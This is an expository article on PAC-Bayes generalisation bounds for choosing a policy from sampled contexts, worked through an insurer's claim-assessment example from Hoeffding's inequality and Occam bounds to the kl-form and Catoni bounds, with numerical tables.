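# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for selecting a learned policy from sampled training contexts

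## The setting: choosing a policy from a finite sample of contexts

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how far a learned rule's performance on new cases can fall below its performance on the cases used to choose it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with high probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to the prior, a probability distribution over candidate rules that the analyst fixes before looking at the data. Learning theorists proved the first such bounds, for classifiers, in the late 1990s. Researchers have since computed them for robot controllers, for systems that learn from logged decisions, and for fine-tuned language models, including models that screen other models' outputs for safety.

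All these uses share one set-up, and most of the difficulty is visible in it before any prior appears.

### Contexts, policies and risk

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to decide whether to pay a claim at once or investigate it, as its most experienced assessor would. The company draws 10,000 claims at random, asks the assessor to decide each one, and looks for a model that reproduces her decisions. The best model it finds matches her on 9,400 of them. The company needs to know how often the model will match her on new claims.

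Each claim is a context, meaning a situation that calls for a response. In other settings, a context might be a prompt or a room that a robot has to cross. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that gives an action for every context. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the same vocabulary for language models in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define a deterministic policy as an assignment of one behaviour to every context, so two models with different weights are the same policy if they behave identically in every context.

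A loss function scores each action from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong). For the claims, the loss is always 0 or 1, but a loss function can also give partial credit as long as its scores stay in that range. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds both the error rate of a safety judge and its Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label.

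The average loss of a policy h over the sample is its empirical risk, r(h). Here r(h) is 0.06, so the empirical agreement, 1 − r(h), is 94%. The company cares about the population risk R(h), the expected loss on a fresh context, or equivalently the out-of-sample accuracy, 1 − R(h). Nobody can compute R(h) directly, because that would require knowing every claim that might arrive and its probability. Alquier (2024) makes the same point about the e-mails a spam filter will receive in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*.

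The theory connects the two quantities by assuming that the n contexts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution as the future contexts and that knowing one gives no information about the next. The distribution can take any form, and Lamb and colleagues allow theirs to include adversarial prompts. They do require the system's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and incoming mix of prompts to be the same in deployment as in the sample. The insurer could not use 10,000 claims from the week after a hailstorm, because its future claims would be a different mix.

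The target, too, is only the assessor's decision. A policy that copies her mistakes scores full marks.

### One policy, fixed in advance

Suppose first that the company had nothing to choose. A vendor delivered a single model before anyone drew the sample. An inequality from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994) then settles the matter. With probability at least 1 − δ,

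R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's accuracy is no more than the square-root term below its sample agreement. Here n is the number of contexts, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is a failure probability that the analyst chooses beforehand, which makes 1 − δ the confidence level. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.0122. A vendor's model with 94% agreement therefore has an accuracy of at least 92.8%, at 95% confidence.

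Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million widens the margin only from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin at a fixed δ, however, takes four times as many claims.

The probability in the statement refers to the draw of the sample, not to the chance that the model errs on the next claim. If many companies each tested one fixed model on their own random sample, at most about one in twenty would get a false guarantee, and no company would know whether its own guarantee was false.

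Alquier's proof starts with Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the expected value of exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))) by exp(nt²/8) for losses between 0 and 1 and any t > 0. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity seldom exceeds its mean by a large factor) then implies that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). This bound is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin.

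The sample size n must be the number of whole contexts. Suppose the insurer's model also writes a 500-token explanation of each decision, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The sample now holds five million tokens, and putting n = 5,000,000 into the formula would wrongly shrink the margin to about a twentieth of a point. Each token depends on the ones before it, and a model that misreads a claim in its first line will probably stay wrong to the last. If the tokens of each response were always right or wrong together, five million of them would give no more information about accuracy than 10,000 verdicts. Each response should therefore get a single score between 0 and 1. Lamb and colleagues accordingly sample whole prompt–response pairs. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a policy acts over many time steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states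 the guarantees in numbers of episodes, or complete runs. Ten responses to one prompt also don't count as ten independent contexts.

### What selection does to the guarantee

The insurer, of course, did not test one model. It searched, and kept the best.

In a toy example, a million policies answer every yes/no context by tossing a fair coin, and each is scored on a sample of 100 contexts. Any given policy has only about an 8 in 10 million chance of agreeing with the assessor on 74 or more of them. But with a million policies, the top scorer will typically have 73 or 74 matches, even though its true accuracy is exactly 50%. At least one policy reaches 73 about nine times in ten.

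A learner who keeps the best of the million coin-tossing policies might report 74% agreement. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 12.2 points, so the formula would seem to certify an accuracy of at least 61.8%, but the policy's true accuracy is 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each policy considered on its own, and it allows the bound to fail on a few unlucky samples. But around 6,000 of the million policies exceed their true accuracy by more than the margin through luck, and the learner selects the luckiest of them.

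The first step of the proof fails if the sample is used to choose h. Hoeffding's lemma requires n independent losses with mean R(h), and the losses of the chosen h on that same sample no longer meet this requirement. Alquier raises this problem for empirical risk minimisation, which selects the policy with the lowest r(h), because the minimiser depends on the data and the inequality covers only a policy fixed in advance.

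Training a neural network is the same kind of search over a far larger set of policies. We can hold back some contexts from training and evaluate the chosen policy on them, which restores the fixed-policy case. Alternatively, we can use a guarantee that holds even when the policy is chosen using the same contexts used to evaluate it.

### A guarantee for every policy at once

Uniform convergence is a guarantee of this second sort. With probability 1 − δ, the margin holds simultaneously for all policies in a class, so it holds for whichever one the learner selects, by whatever method. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes uniform convergence as the earliest and most popular mathematical tool for proving generalisation and traces it to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971.

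For a finite class the argument takes one line. If the class has M policies and each one exceeds a margin s with probability at most exp(−2ns²), then the probability that any of them does is at most M times that. This is the union bound. Solving for s as before gives

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ), for all M policies at once.

The coin-tossers now get a margin of 29 points and a certified accuracy of 45%, which is correct but not useful. With 10,000 contexts, the margin for the same million candidates falls to 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for a policy fixed in advance. Being able to choose from a million candidates is worth that increase of less than two points.

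At the scale of neural networks, the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it permits 100% error and so adds nothing to what one knew without data. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings, so ln M is about 11 million. On the insurer's sample of 10,000 contexts, the margin is then about 2,350 percentage points. Counted this way, the bound is vacuous for any network with more than roughly 1,800 such weights. It is also vacuous if we count behaviours instead of weights. If a million different claims are possible, with two answers to each, there are 2 to the power one million policies in Qiu and colleagues' sense, and the margin is still about 590 points.

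Counting policies is crude, though, because many of them give identical answers on any particular sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better measure, the VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A class of policies shatters a set of contexts if, for every possible pattern of yes/no answers on that set, some policy in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

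The rule "investigate if the fraud score exceeds some threshold" has infinitely many possible thresholds, so ln M is infinite. But on 10,000 claims with different scores, these thresholds produce only 10,001 patterns of answers. The class can label a single claim either way, but no threshold results in investigating the lower-scoring of two claims and paying the higher-scoring one, so its VC dimension is 1. In general, once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, the number of patterns grows like a power of n instead of doubling with every new context. The margin then shrinks towards zero as contexts accumulate, even for an infinite class.

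These bounds require a sample larger than the network's VC dimension, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states, and large networks do not come near meeting that requirement. For networks built from rectified linear units, the most common building block, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers grows essentially as W·L·log W, so it exceeds the number of weights and increases with depth. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a first layer of only 72 hidden units already makes such bounds vacuous. Those units have about 56,000 weights, close to the number of training images.

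A different measure of the class would not give a better guarantee if it depended only on the class and the sample size. Dziugaite and Roy describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on image collections after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still reached nearly zero training error. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, this means near-perfect accuracy on the sample and 10% accuracy on fresh random labels. A uniform guarantee that holds for every distribution must cover this case, so its margin for that class and sample size must be about 90 points or more. The same margin applies when the labels are real and the network does generalise.

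Considering only the networks that training reaches does not always help either. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which gradient descent, the usual training method, outputs only classifiers with test error below some small ε. They proved that two-sided uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between sample and population in both directions, gives a guarantee no better than 1 − ε even when applied only to those classifiers. Because they designed the problems for this purpose, their result establishes that the approach can fail this badly, but not how often it does.

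### Where PAC-Bayes came from

The name PAC-Bayes joins two traditions. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can acquire without explicit programming in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, and Alquier traces the term "probably approximately correct" to that paper. Guarantees in this style need no assumption about the distribution of contexts. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which can use what an expert already knows about which policies are likely to work. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, combined the two. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the earliest PAC-Bayes bounds covered yes/no classification in the special case where some policy in the class makes no errors. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, extended them and gave the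 field its name. The journal version, McAllester (1999), presents the theorems as an alternative to VC dimension. The approach is attractive, as McAllester (2003) explains in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, because domain knowledge enters through the prior and the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true.

In the insurer's case, the change affects the term ln M. The union bound applies this same term to every policy, including those that no training run would produce. McAllester let the term vary with the prior, small where the prior puts much of its probability and large elsewhere, so it can be small even for a policy from a very large class.

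## The bound for a list of policies weighted by a prior

The union bound gave each of M policies an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the proof also works with unequal shares. Before it draws any claims, the insurer lists the candidate policies and gives each policy h a weight P(h) of zero or more, so that the weights sum to at most 1. These weights are the prior. The list may be infinite, as long as it is countable, meaning that every policy on it can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

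### Sharing out the failure probability

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure probability, so for any one policy h on the list, the insurer can use P(h)δ instead of δ. The probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than √( ln(1/(P(h)δ)) / (2n) ) is then at most P(h)δ.

Now add up these allowances. The probability that at least one policy on the list exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, and that sum is at most δ because the weights total no more than 1. The logarithm splits into ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy on the list at once,

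1 − R(h) ≥ 1 − r(h) − √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Accuracy is at least agreement minus a margin that now differs from policy to policy. The part of the margin that depends on the policy, ln(1/P(h)), is the complexity term.

This bound is usually called an Occam bound, and McAllester credits it to his 1998 paper. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Requential Coding* when they certify language models with billions of parameters. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes δ as a "confidence budget" that the prior distributes among the policies. With equal weights of 1/M, the bound has the same ln M term as the ordinary union bound.

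Unequal weights can greatly reduce the margin for a favoured policy while increasing the margins for the others only slightly. Suppose the insurer has a million candidates and 10,000 claims, with δ = 0.05. Equal weights give every candidate a margin of 2.90 points. Now suppose the insurer puts half the prior on a vendor's model that it already trusts and spreads the other half equally over a million alternatives. The vendor's model gets a margin of 1.36 points, close to the 1.22 it would have had as the only candidate. The margin of each alternative rises from 2.90 to 2.96.

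The weights on an infinite list must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The textbook suggests a weight of 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th policy, because these weights add up to 1 and shrink almost as slowly as an infinite list allows. The complexity term of the i-th policy is then about 2 ln i, compared with ln i under equal weights on a list of only i policies. For the millionth policy on the insurer's list, this raises the margin from 2.9 points to 3.9.

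### The insurer's certificate

Suppose the insurer's search ends with a model that matches the assessor on 9,700 of the 10,000 claims. The bound that the insurer can certify depends on the weight it gave this model before seeing the sample.

If the weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the complexity term is 1,000 × ln 2 = 693.1. Adding ln(1/0.05), which is 3.0, gives 696.1. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0348, and the square root of that is 0.187, a margin of 18.7 points. The certified accuracy is 97% minus this margin, or about 78.3%. If the weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the sum is 72.3, the margin is 6.0 points and the certified accuracy is about 91.0%.

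Such small weights arise naturally, since a policy that takes 100 bits to write down in a code fixed beforehand can have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The second policy's failure allowance is only about 4 × 10⁻³², but the bound remains useful because the weight appears inside a logarithm, which is itself under a square root. Once the weight falls below about 2⁻⁶³⁷⁰, the insurer can no longer certify that its model beats a coin toss.

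Raising the confidence level, by contrast, barely lowers the certificate here. In the first case ln(1/δ) contributes only 3 of the 696 nats, so cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million lowers the certificate from 78.3% to 78.2%.

### When the policy makes no mistakes on the sample

When each decision is either right or wrong, a different, shorter argument gives a much better guarantee for a policy that agrees with the assessor on every sampled claim.

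Suppose a policy errs on a fraction ε of all claims. It gets any one sampled claim right with probability 1 − ε, and because the claims are independent, it gets all n right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε never exceeds e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εn). A policy with a higher error rate is even less likely to come through unscathed. Setting e^(−εn) equal to the allowance P(h)δ, solving for ε and adding up the allowances as before gives the following. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list that makes no mistakes on the sample satisfies

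R(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This bound has no square root, so halving it takes twice as many claims instead of four times as many. For the insurer, a policy that makes no errors on the 10,000 sampled claims has an error rate of at most 696.1/10,000, or about 7.0%, if its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and at most 0.72% if its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Hoeffding's version gives 18.7% and 6.0%.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, attributes the difference to variance. The number of errors a policy makes on a sample varies less when its true error rate is near 0 than when it is near one half. Hoeffding's margin has to cover the worst case, so it is wider than necessary for a policy that is nearly always right.

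This matters for the insurer's actual model, since 97% is much closer to perfect than to a coin toss. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, derives an Occam bound suited to low error rates. Writing c for (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n and solving his inequality for the risk gives

R(h) ≤ r(h) + c + √( c² + 2c·r(h) ).

With no errors on the sample this comes to 2c, twice the bound for perfect agreement, but it also covers policies that make a few mistakes. Langford uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation, and finds the largest error rate at which a policy would still have probability at least P(h)δ of making so few errors. In the same way, any bound for a single fixed policy can be extended to the whole list by replacing δ with P(h)δ.

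| Prior weight of the chosen policy | Accuracy certified at 97% agreement, from Hoeffding | Same, from McAllester's low-error form | Same, from Langford's exact binomial | Error bound at perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed in advance) | 95.8% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 0.03% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 91.0% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 0.72% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 78.3% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 7.0% |

For the policy of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the exact calculation raises the certified accuracy by nearly eight points over Hoeffding's form, without requiring more data. Hoeffding's form is still used mainly because it is easy to read.

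### What the proof asks of the prior

The proof requires only that the weights add up to at most 1, not that policies with large weights are more likely to be good. Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks for this reason, and McAllester's tutorial likewise assumes no relationship between the weights on rules and nature's distribution over situations. Unlike in Bayesian inference, where a false prior can lead to false conclusions, a false prior here can only weaken the conclusions.

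A poorly chosen prior often weakens the certificates only slightly. Suppose the insurer misjudges the problem and gives its eventual choice a weight a million times smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The Hoeffding certificate drops from 91.0% to 90.4%. A weight of zero is the one mistake that nothing can repair, because ln(1/P(h)) is then infinite and the insurer can certify nothing about that policy, however well it performs.

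As with equal weights, the bound holds however the learner searches the list. McAllester points out that a learner that has searched only part of the list can still report a valid guarantee for the policy it found.

A natural method is to pick the policy with the best certificate. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* analyses this rule, with δ set to 1/n, and proves it consistent, meaning its risk approaches the best available on the list as the sample grows. The rule can prefer a policy that does worse on the sample. Using Hoeffding's form, the insurer would choose any model of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ with more than about 84.4% agreement over its 97% model of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That may well be the wrong choice, since the certificate is only a lower limit and the 97% model may be far more accurate than its certificate guarantees.

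The prior must still be chosen before the data are seen. If a learner could give a weight of 1 to the winner of the million coin-tossing policies after seeing their scores, the complexity term would vanish and the bound would give the same false certificate as the formula for a single fixed policy. The proof would fail at its first step, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a failure probability that doesn't depend on the sample. Langford describes the correct order as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner hands over the prior, the examples are drawn, the learner names a policy, and the verifier then computes the bound. An insurer that changes its weights after a disappointing result therefore needs new claims to compute a valid bound.

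### Occam learning, and whether simplicity matters

The name "Occam bound" comes from work on simple explanations. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a method for quickly finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any set of observations is also a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense, so a learner that compresses its data will probably predict well.

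Kearns and Vazirani set out the argument in a textbook chapter, *Occam's Razor*. An Occam algorithm outputs a hypothesis that fits all m examples and whose length in bits grows more slowly than m, for instance like √m. The perfect-agreement bound on its error therefore shrinks towards zero as m grows. The bound is 0.72% for a 100-bit policy and 10,000 claims, and 0.07% for a 1,000-bit policy and a million claims. A lookup table that stores every claim with its answer also fits perfectly, but it needs more than one bit per claim, so its error bound never falls below 69% however many claims it stores.

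*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that the theorem comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler theories deserve preference, if "simple" means "short to describe". *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects that the proof depends on there being few short programs, and that any other small set would do. Its example is a numbered list of yes/no rules, from which the learner may use only those whose number is m^(m^m) for a prime m no larger than the sample size. For a sample of 10,000 claims, there are 1,229 such rules. Nearly all of them are extremely long programs, yet if one fits the whole sample, its error rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

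The objection seems right to me as a reading of the proof, and it needs only one qualification.

If the list is fixed in advance, each of these long programs can be identified by its place on the list, which serves as a short name. The penalty in the bound depends on the length of that name, however long the program itself is.

Philosophers have argued over the same point. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses, and argued that it learns just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such an algorithm is ill-defined because descriptions can grow without limit, so there may be no most complex hypothesis. But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They consider the case for simplicity practical.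 Since length starts at zero, a learner who knows little about a problem can begin with the shortest hypotheses and try longer ones until one fits.

A prior that favours short policies will give the insurer a good certificate only if some short policy matches the assessor well. Otherwise, the certificate will be poor but still valid.

### Where a list falls short

Langford proved that nobody can improve the bound much using only the quantities that appear in it. For any prior, sample size, error count and δ, he constructed a problem on which the exact binomial version fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% when δ is 5%. The policies in his construction make errors independently of one another.

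The union bound adds up the failure probabilities allotted to the policies as if no two of their bounds ever failed on the same sample. With real candidates, these failures usually overlap. Two copies of a network that differ slightly in one weight will give the same answer on almost every claim, so a sample that makes one look better than it is will do the same for the other. In the extreme case, which Langford mentions, every policy on the list is the same, and the bound for a single fixed policy would have been enough.

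The problem is worse for real-valued network weights, because a smooth prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero and therefore an infinite complexity term. *Occam's hammer* describes the weighted union bound as essentially useful only for countable lists. The general PAC-Bayes theorem avoids this problem by certifying a distribution over policies, so the complexity term can depend on the total prior probability of a neighbourhood of similar networks. For a single policy on a countable list, the simpler bound is slightly tighter. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) calculates that a standard form of the general theorem adds ln(2√n) to the complexity term in that case, or about 5.3 nats for the insurer's 10,000 claims.

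## The general theorem for distributions over policies

Some policy classes are continuous, such as the rules "investigate if the fraud score exceeds t" with t between 0 and 1. A smooth prior over these rules assigns zero probability to any single threshold but positive probability to an interval of thresholds. The general PAC-Bayes theorem therefore gives a guarantee for a distribution Q over policies instead of for a single policy.

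### What the theorem certifies

Q is the posterior, and the learner may choose it after seeing the sample, by any method. To decide a claim, the insurer draws a policy h at random from Q and applies it, then draws afresh for the next claim. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, calls such a randomised policy a Gibbs classifier. Its empirical risk r(Q) is the average of r(h) over policies drawn from Q, and its population risk R(Q) is the average of R(h). (Certifying one fixed policy drawn from Q takes a further step, which comes later.)

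The complexity term is now the KL divergence from Q to the prior P,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

where Q(h) and P(h) are probabilities on a list and densities on a continuous class. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. So a learner who ignores the sample and keeps the prior pays nothing for complexity. If Q puts all its weight on one policy from a list, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before. If Q is the prior restricted to some set A of policies and rescaled to add up to 1, the ratio Q(h)/P(h) equals 1/P(A) throughout A, so the divergence is ln(1/P(A)). And if Q puts weight where P has none, as it does when it picks out a single threshold under a smooth prior, the divergence is infinite.

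In the threshold example, each of the 10,001 possible patterns of answers on the sample corresponds to one interval of t. Suppose the insurer finds an interval that matches the assessor on 97% of the claims and has prior weight 1/10,001. If Q is uniform on that interval, KL(Q‖P) is ln 10,001, or 9.2 nats, and the theorem certifies an accuracy of 95.9%.

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, uses the same construction for any class, restricting the prior to the group of policies that give the same answers as the chosen policy on the sample. This connects the theorem to the VC dimension. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns of answers on n contexts, so at least one such group has a complexity term of no more than d ln(en/d). The term can be much smaller if the chosen policy belongs to a group with high prior probability.

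Spreading Q out can also help when the policies form a list. McAllester notes that the guarantee improves when Q covers exponentially many policies with similar empirical risks. Suppose the insurer's 97% model has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ but belongs to a family of 2⁹⁰⁰ near-copies, each with the same weight and average agreement. Together they have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so spreading Q evenly over the family cuts the complexity term from 693 nats to 69.

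### The proof

The proof below is Seeger's, with a sharper constant from Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. It measures the gap between sample and population by the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one with probability p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart.

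The difficulty, as with the list, is that the learner picks Q after seeing the sample. The change-of-measure inequality gets round this by relating an average under Q to an average under P, which the insurer fixed in advance. Writing E_Q and E_P for these averages, it states that for any function φ of the policy,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp φ(h)].

To prove it, define a distribution G by reweighting the prior, so that G(h) = P(h) exp φ(h) / E_P[exp φ(h)]. Writing out the divergence from Q to G gives

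KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ(h)] + ln E_P[exp φ(h)].

The left side cannot be negative, so the inequality follows, with equality when Q = G. Alquier credits the inequality to Kullback for finite classes and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. If φ(h) measures how misleading the sample is about h, a learner can raise the average of φ by concentrating Q on the most misleading policies, but doing so increases the KL divergence of Q from P.

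The next step is to show that the prior average on the right is seldom large. Fix one policy h and set φ(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)). With yes/no losses, the policy makes exactly k errors with probability C(n,k) R(h)^k (1 − R(h))^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of n. If it does make k errors, then

exp φ(h) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / [ R(h)^k (1 − R(h))^(n−k) ].

The unknown risk R(h) cancels when we multiply the two, leaving C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k). This is the probability that a coin with a k/n chance of heads gives exactly k heads in n tosses, so it is at most 1. There are n + 1 possible values of k, so the average of exp φ(h) over samples is at most n + 1.

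Maurer lowered Seeger's constant from n + 1 to 2√n for samples of at least 8, which for the insurer means 200 instead of 10,001. He also proved that the average is at least √n for yes/no losses (unless the policy is always right or always wrong), so the constant can be lowered further by at most a factor of 2. The upper limit holds for all losses between 0 and 1, because yes/no losses give the largest average among losses with the same mean.

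Since the limit holds for each policy, it also holds on average over policies drawn from P. We can take the averages over samples and over policies in either order, because P does not depend on the sample. So the average over samples of E_P[exp φ(h)] is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality then implies that E_P[exp φ(h)] ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.

For any such sample, the change-of-measure inequality gives E_Q[n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ), whatever Q is. And because kl is a convex function, kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is no larger than the average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) under Q. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution Q at once,

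kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof uses probability only to bound the prior average, which does not depend on Q. The change-of-measure inequality always holds for any two distributions, so the proof doesn't have to divide δ among the possible choices of Q. According to Maurer, the loosest step is Markov's inequality.

### The square-root form and the kl form

The theorem limits R(Q) only indirectly. The quickest way to get an explicit limit is Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which gives

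R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the square-root bound, and it looks like the Hoeffding form for a list with ln(1/P(h)) replaced by KL(Q‖P). McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, proved the first bound of this kind for general classes, with a different proof and larger constants. Besides KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), his numerator contained (5/2) ln n + 8, which is 31.0 nats for 10,000 claims. His 2003 paper reduced this to ln n + 2, or 11.2 nats, and Maurer's corresponding term, ln(2√n), is 5.3 nats.

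The alternative is to invert kl exactly. The limit on R(Q) is then the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side of the theorem. There is no explicit formula for this p, as *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) points out, but it is easy to find by bisection because kl(r(Q)‖p) rises steadily from zero to infinity as p goes from r(Q) to 1. Bisection starts with the interval from r(Q) to 1. Each step evaluates kl at the midpoint and keeps the lower half if the value exceeds the right-hand side, or the upper half otherwise. Twenty steps locate p to within one millionth. Seeger recommends Newton's method, which usually takes fewer steps.

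Take the insurer's model with 97% agreement and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and let Q put all its weight on that model. The complexity term is 693.1 nats, and ln(2√n/δ) = ln(200/0.05) = 8.3, so the right-hand side is 701.4/10,000 = 0.0701. Trying p = 0.14 gives

kl(0.03‖0.14) = 0.03 ln(0.03/0.14) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.86) = −0.0462 + 0.1168 = 0.0705,

which is slightly too large, while p = 0.139 gives 0.0696, which is slightly too small. The solution is p = 0.1396, so the certified accuracy is 86.0%, compared with 78.3% from Hoeffding's form. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the right-hand side is 0.00776 and p is 0.0563. The certified accuracy rises from 91.0% to 94.4%. Both figures are within about a tenth of a point of what Langford's exact binomial calculation gave for a list, and the kl form also covers continuous classes.

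The kl form is tighter than the square-root form because it accounts for variance, as it did for the list. When p is close to r, kl(r‖p) is roughly (p − r)²/(2p(1 − p)). Pinsker's inequality in effect replaces p(1 − p) by its maximum, 1/4, so the square-root form is almost as tight for a policy that is right about half the time. With 60% agreement and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, both forms certify 53.8%. They differ most when the policy makes no errors on the sample. Then kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), and the kl form matches the separate bound for perfect agreement almost exactly. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it gives an error rate of at most 6.8%.

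A learner who trains a network by minimising the bound will usually prefer an explicit formula. One such formula is R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − s/2) + B/(s(1 − s/2)), where B is the right-hand side of the theorem and s can be any number between 0 and 2. It follows from the kl form, and Alquier attributes it to Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin. With the best s, it certifies 80.4% for the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ model. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) trains with the smaller of two explicit bounds, one of them from Pinsker's inequality. Training with an explicit formula doesn't loosen the final certificate, because the kl form holds for every Q and the learner can invert it exactly after training.

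### Catoni's bound and its temperature

Other choices of φ in the same proof give other bounds. With φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)) for some number λ > 0 chosen in advance, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp φ(h) over samples by exp(λ²/(8n)), and the remaining steps give

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier builds his tutorial on this bound, which he takes from an early preprint by Catoni. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), and substituting this value gives another square-root bound.

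Catoni's 2007 monograph replaces Hoeffding's lemma with an exact calculation for yes/no losses. Write a for λ/n. On one claim, the average of exp(−a × loss) is 1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−a)), and on n independent claims the average of exp(−λr(h)) is that number to the power n. The function

φ(h) = −n ln(1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−a))) − λ r(h)

therefore satisfies a very convenient condition: the average of exp φ(h) over samples is exactly 1. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

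R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −( λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) ).

This bound has no ln(2√n) term, but the insurer has to fix λ before seeing the sample. A bad choice of λ can make the bound much looser, as the table shows for the model with 97% agreement.

| Form of the bound | Certified accuracy, prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | Certified accuracy, prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, McAllester's 2003 constants | 78.2% | 90.5% |
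| Square root, Maurer's constant | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| kl form, inverted numerically | 86.0% | 94.4% |
| Catoni, λ = 1,000 | 26.4% | 89.3% |
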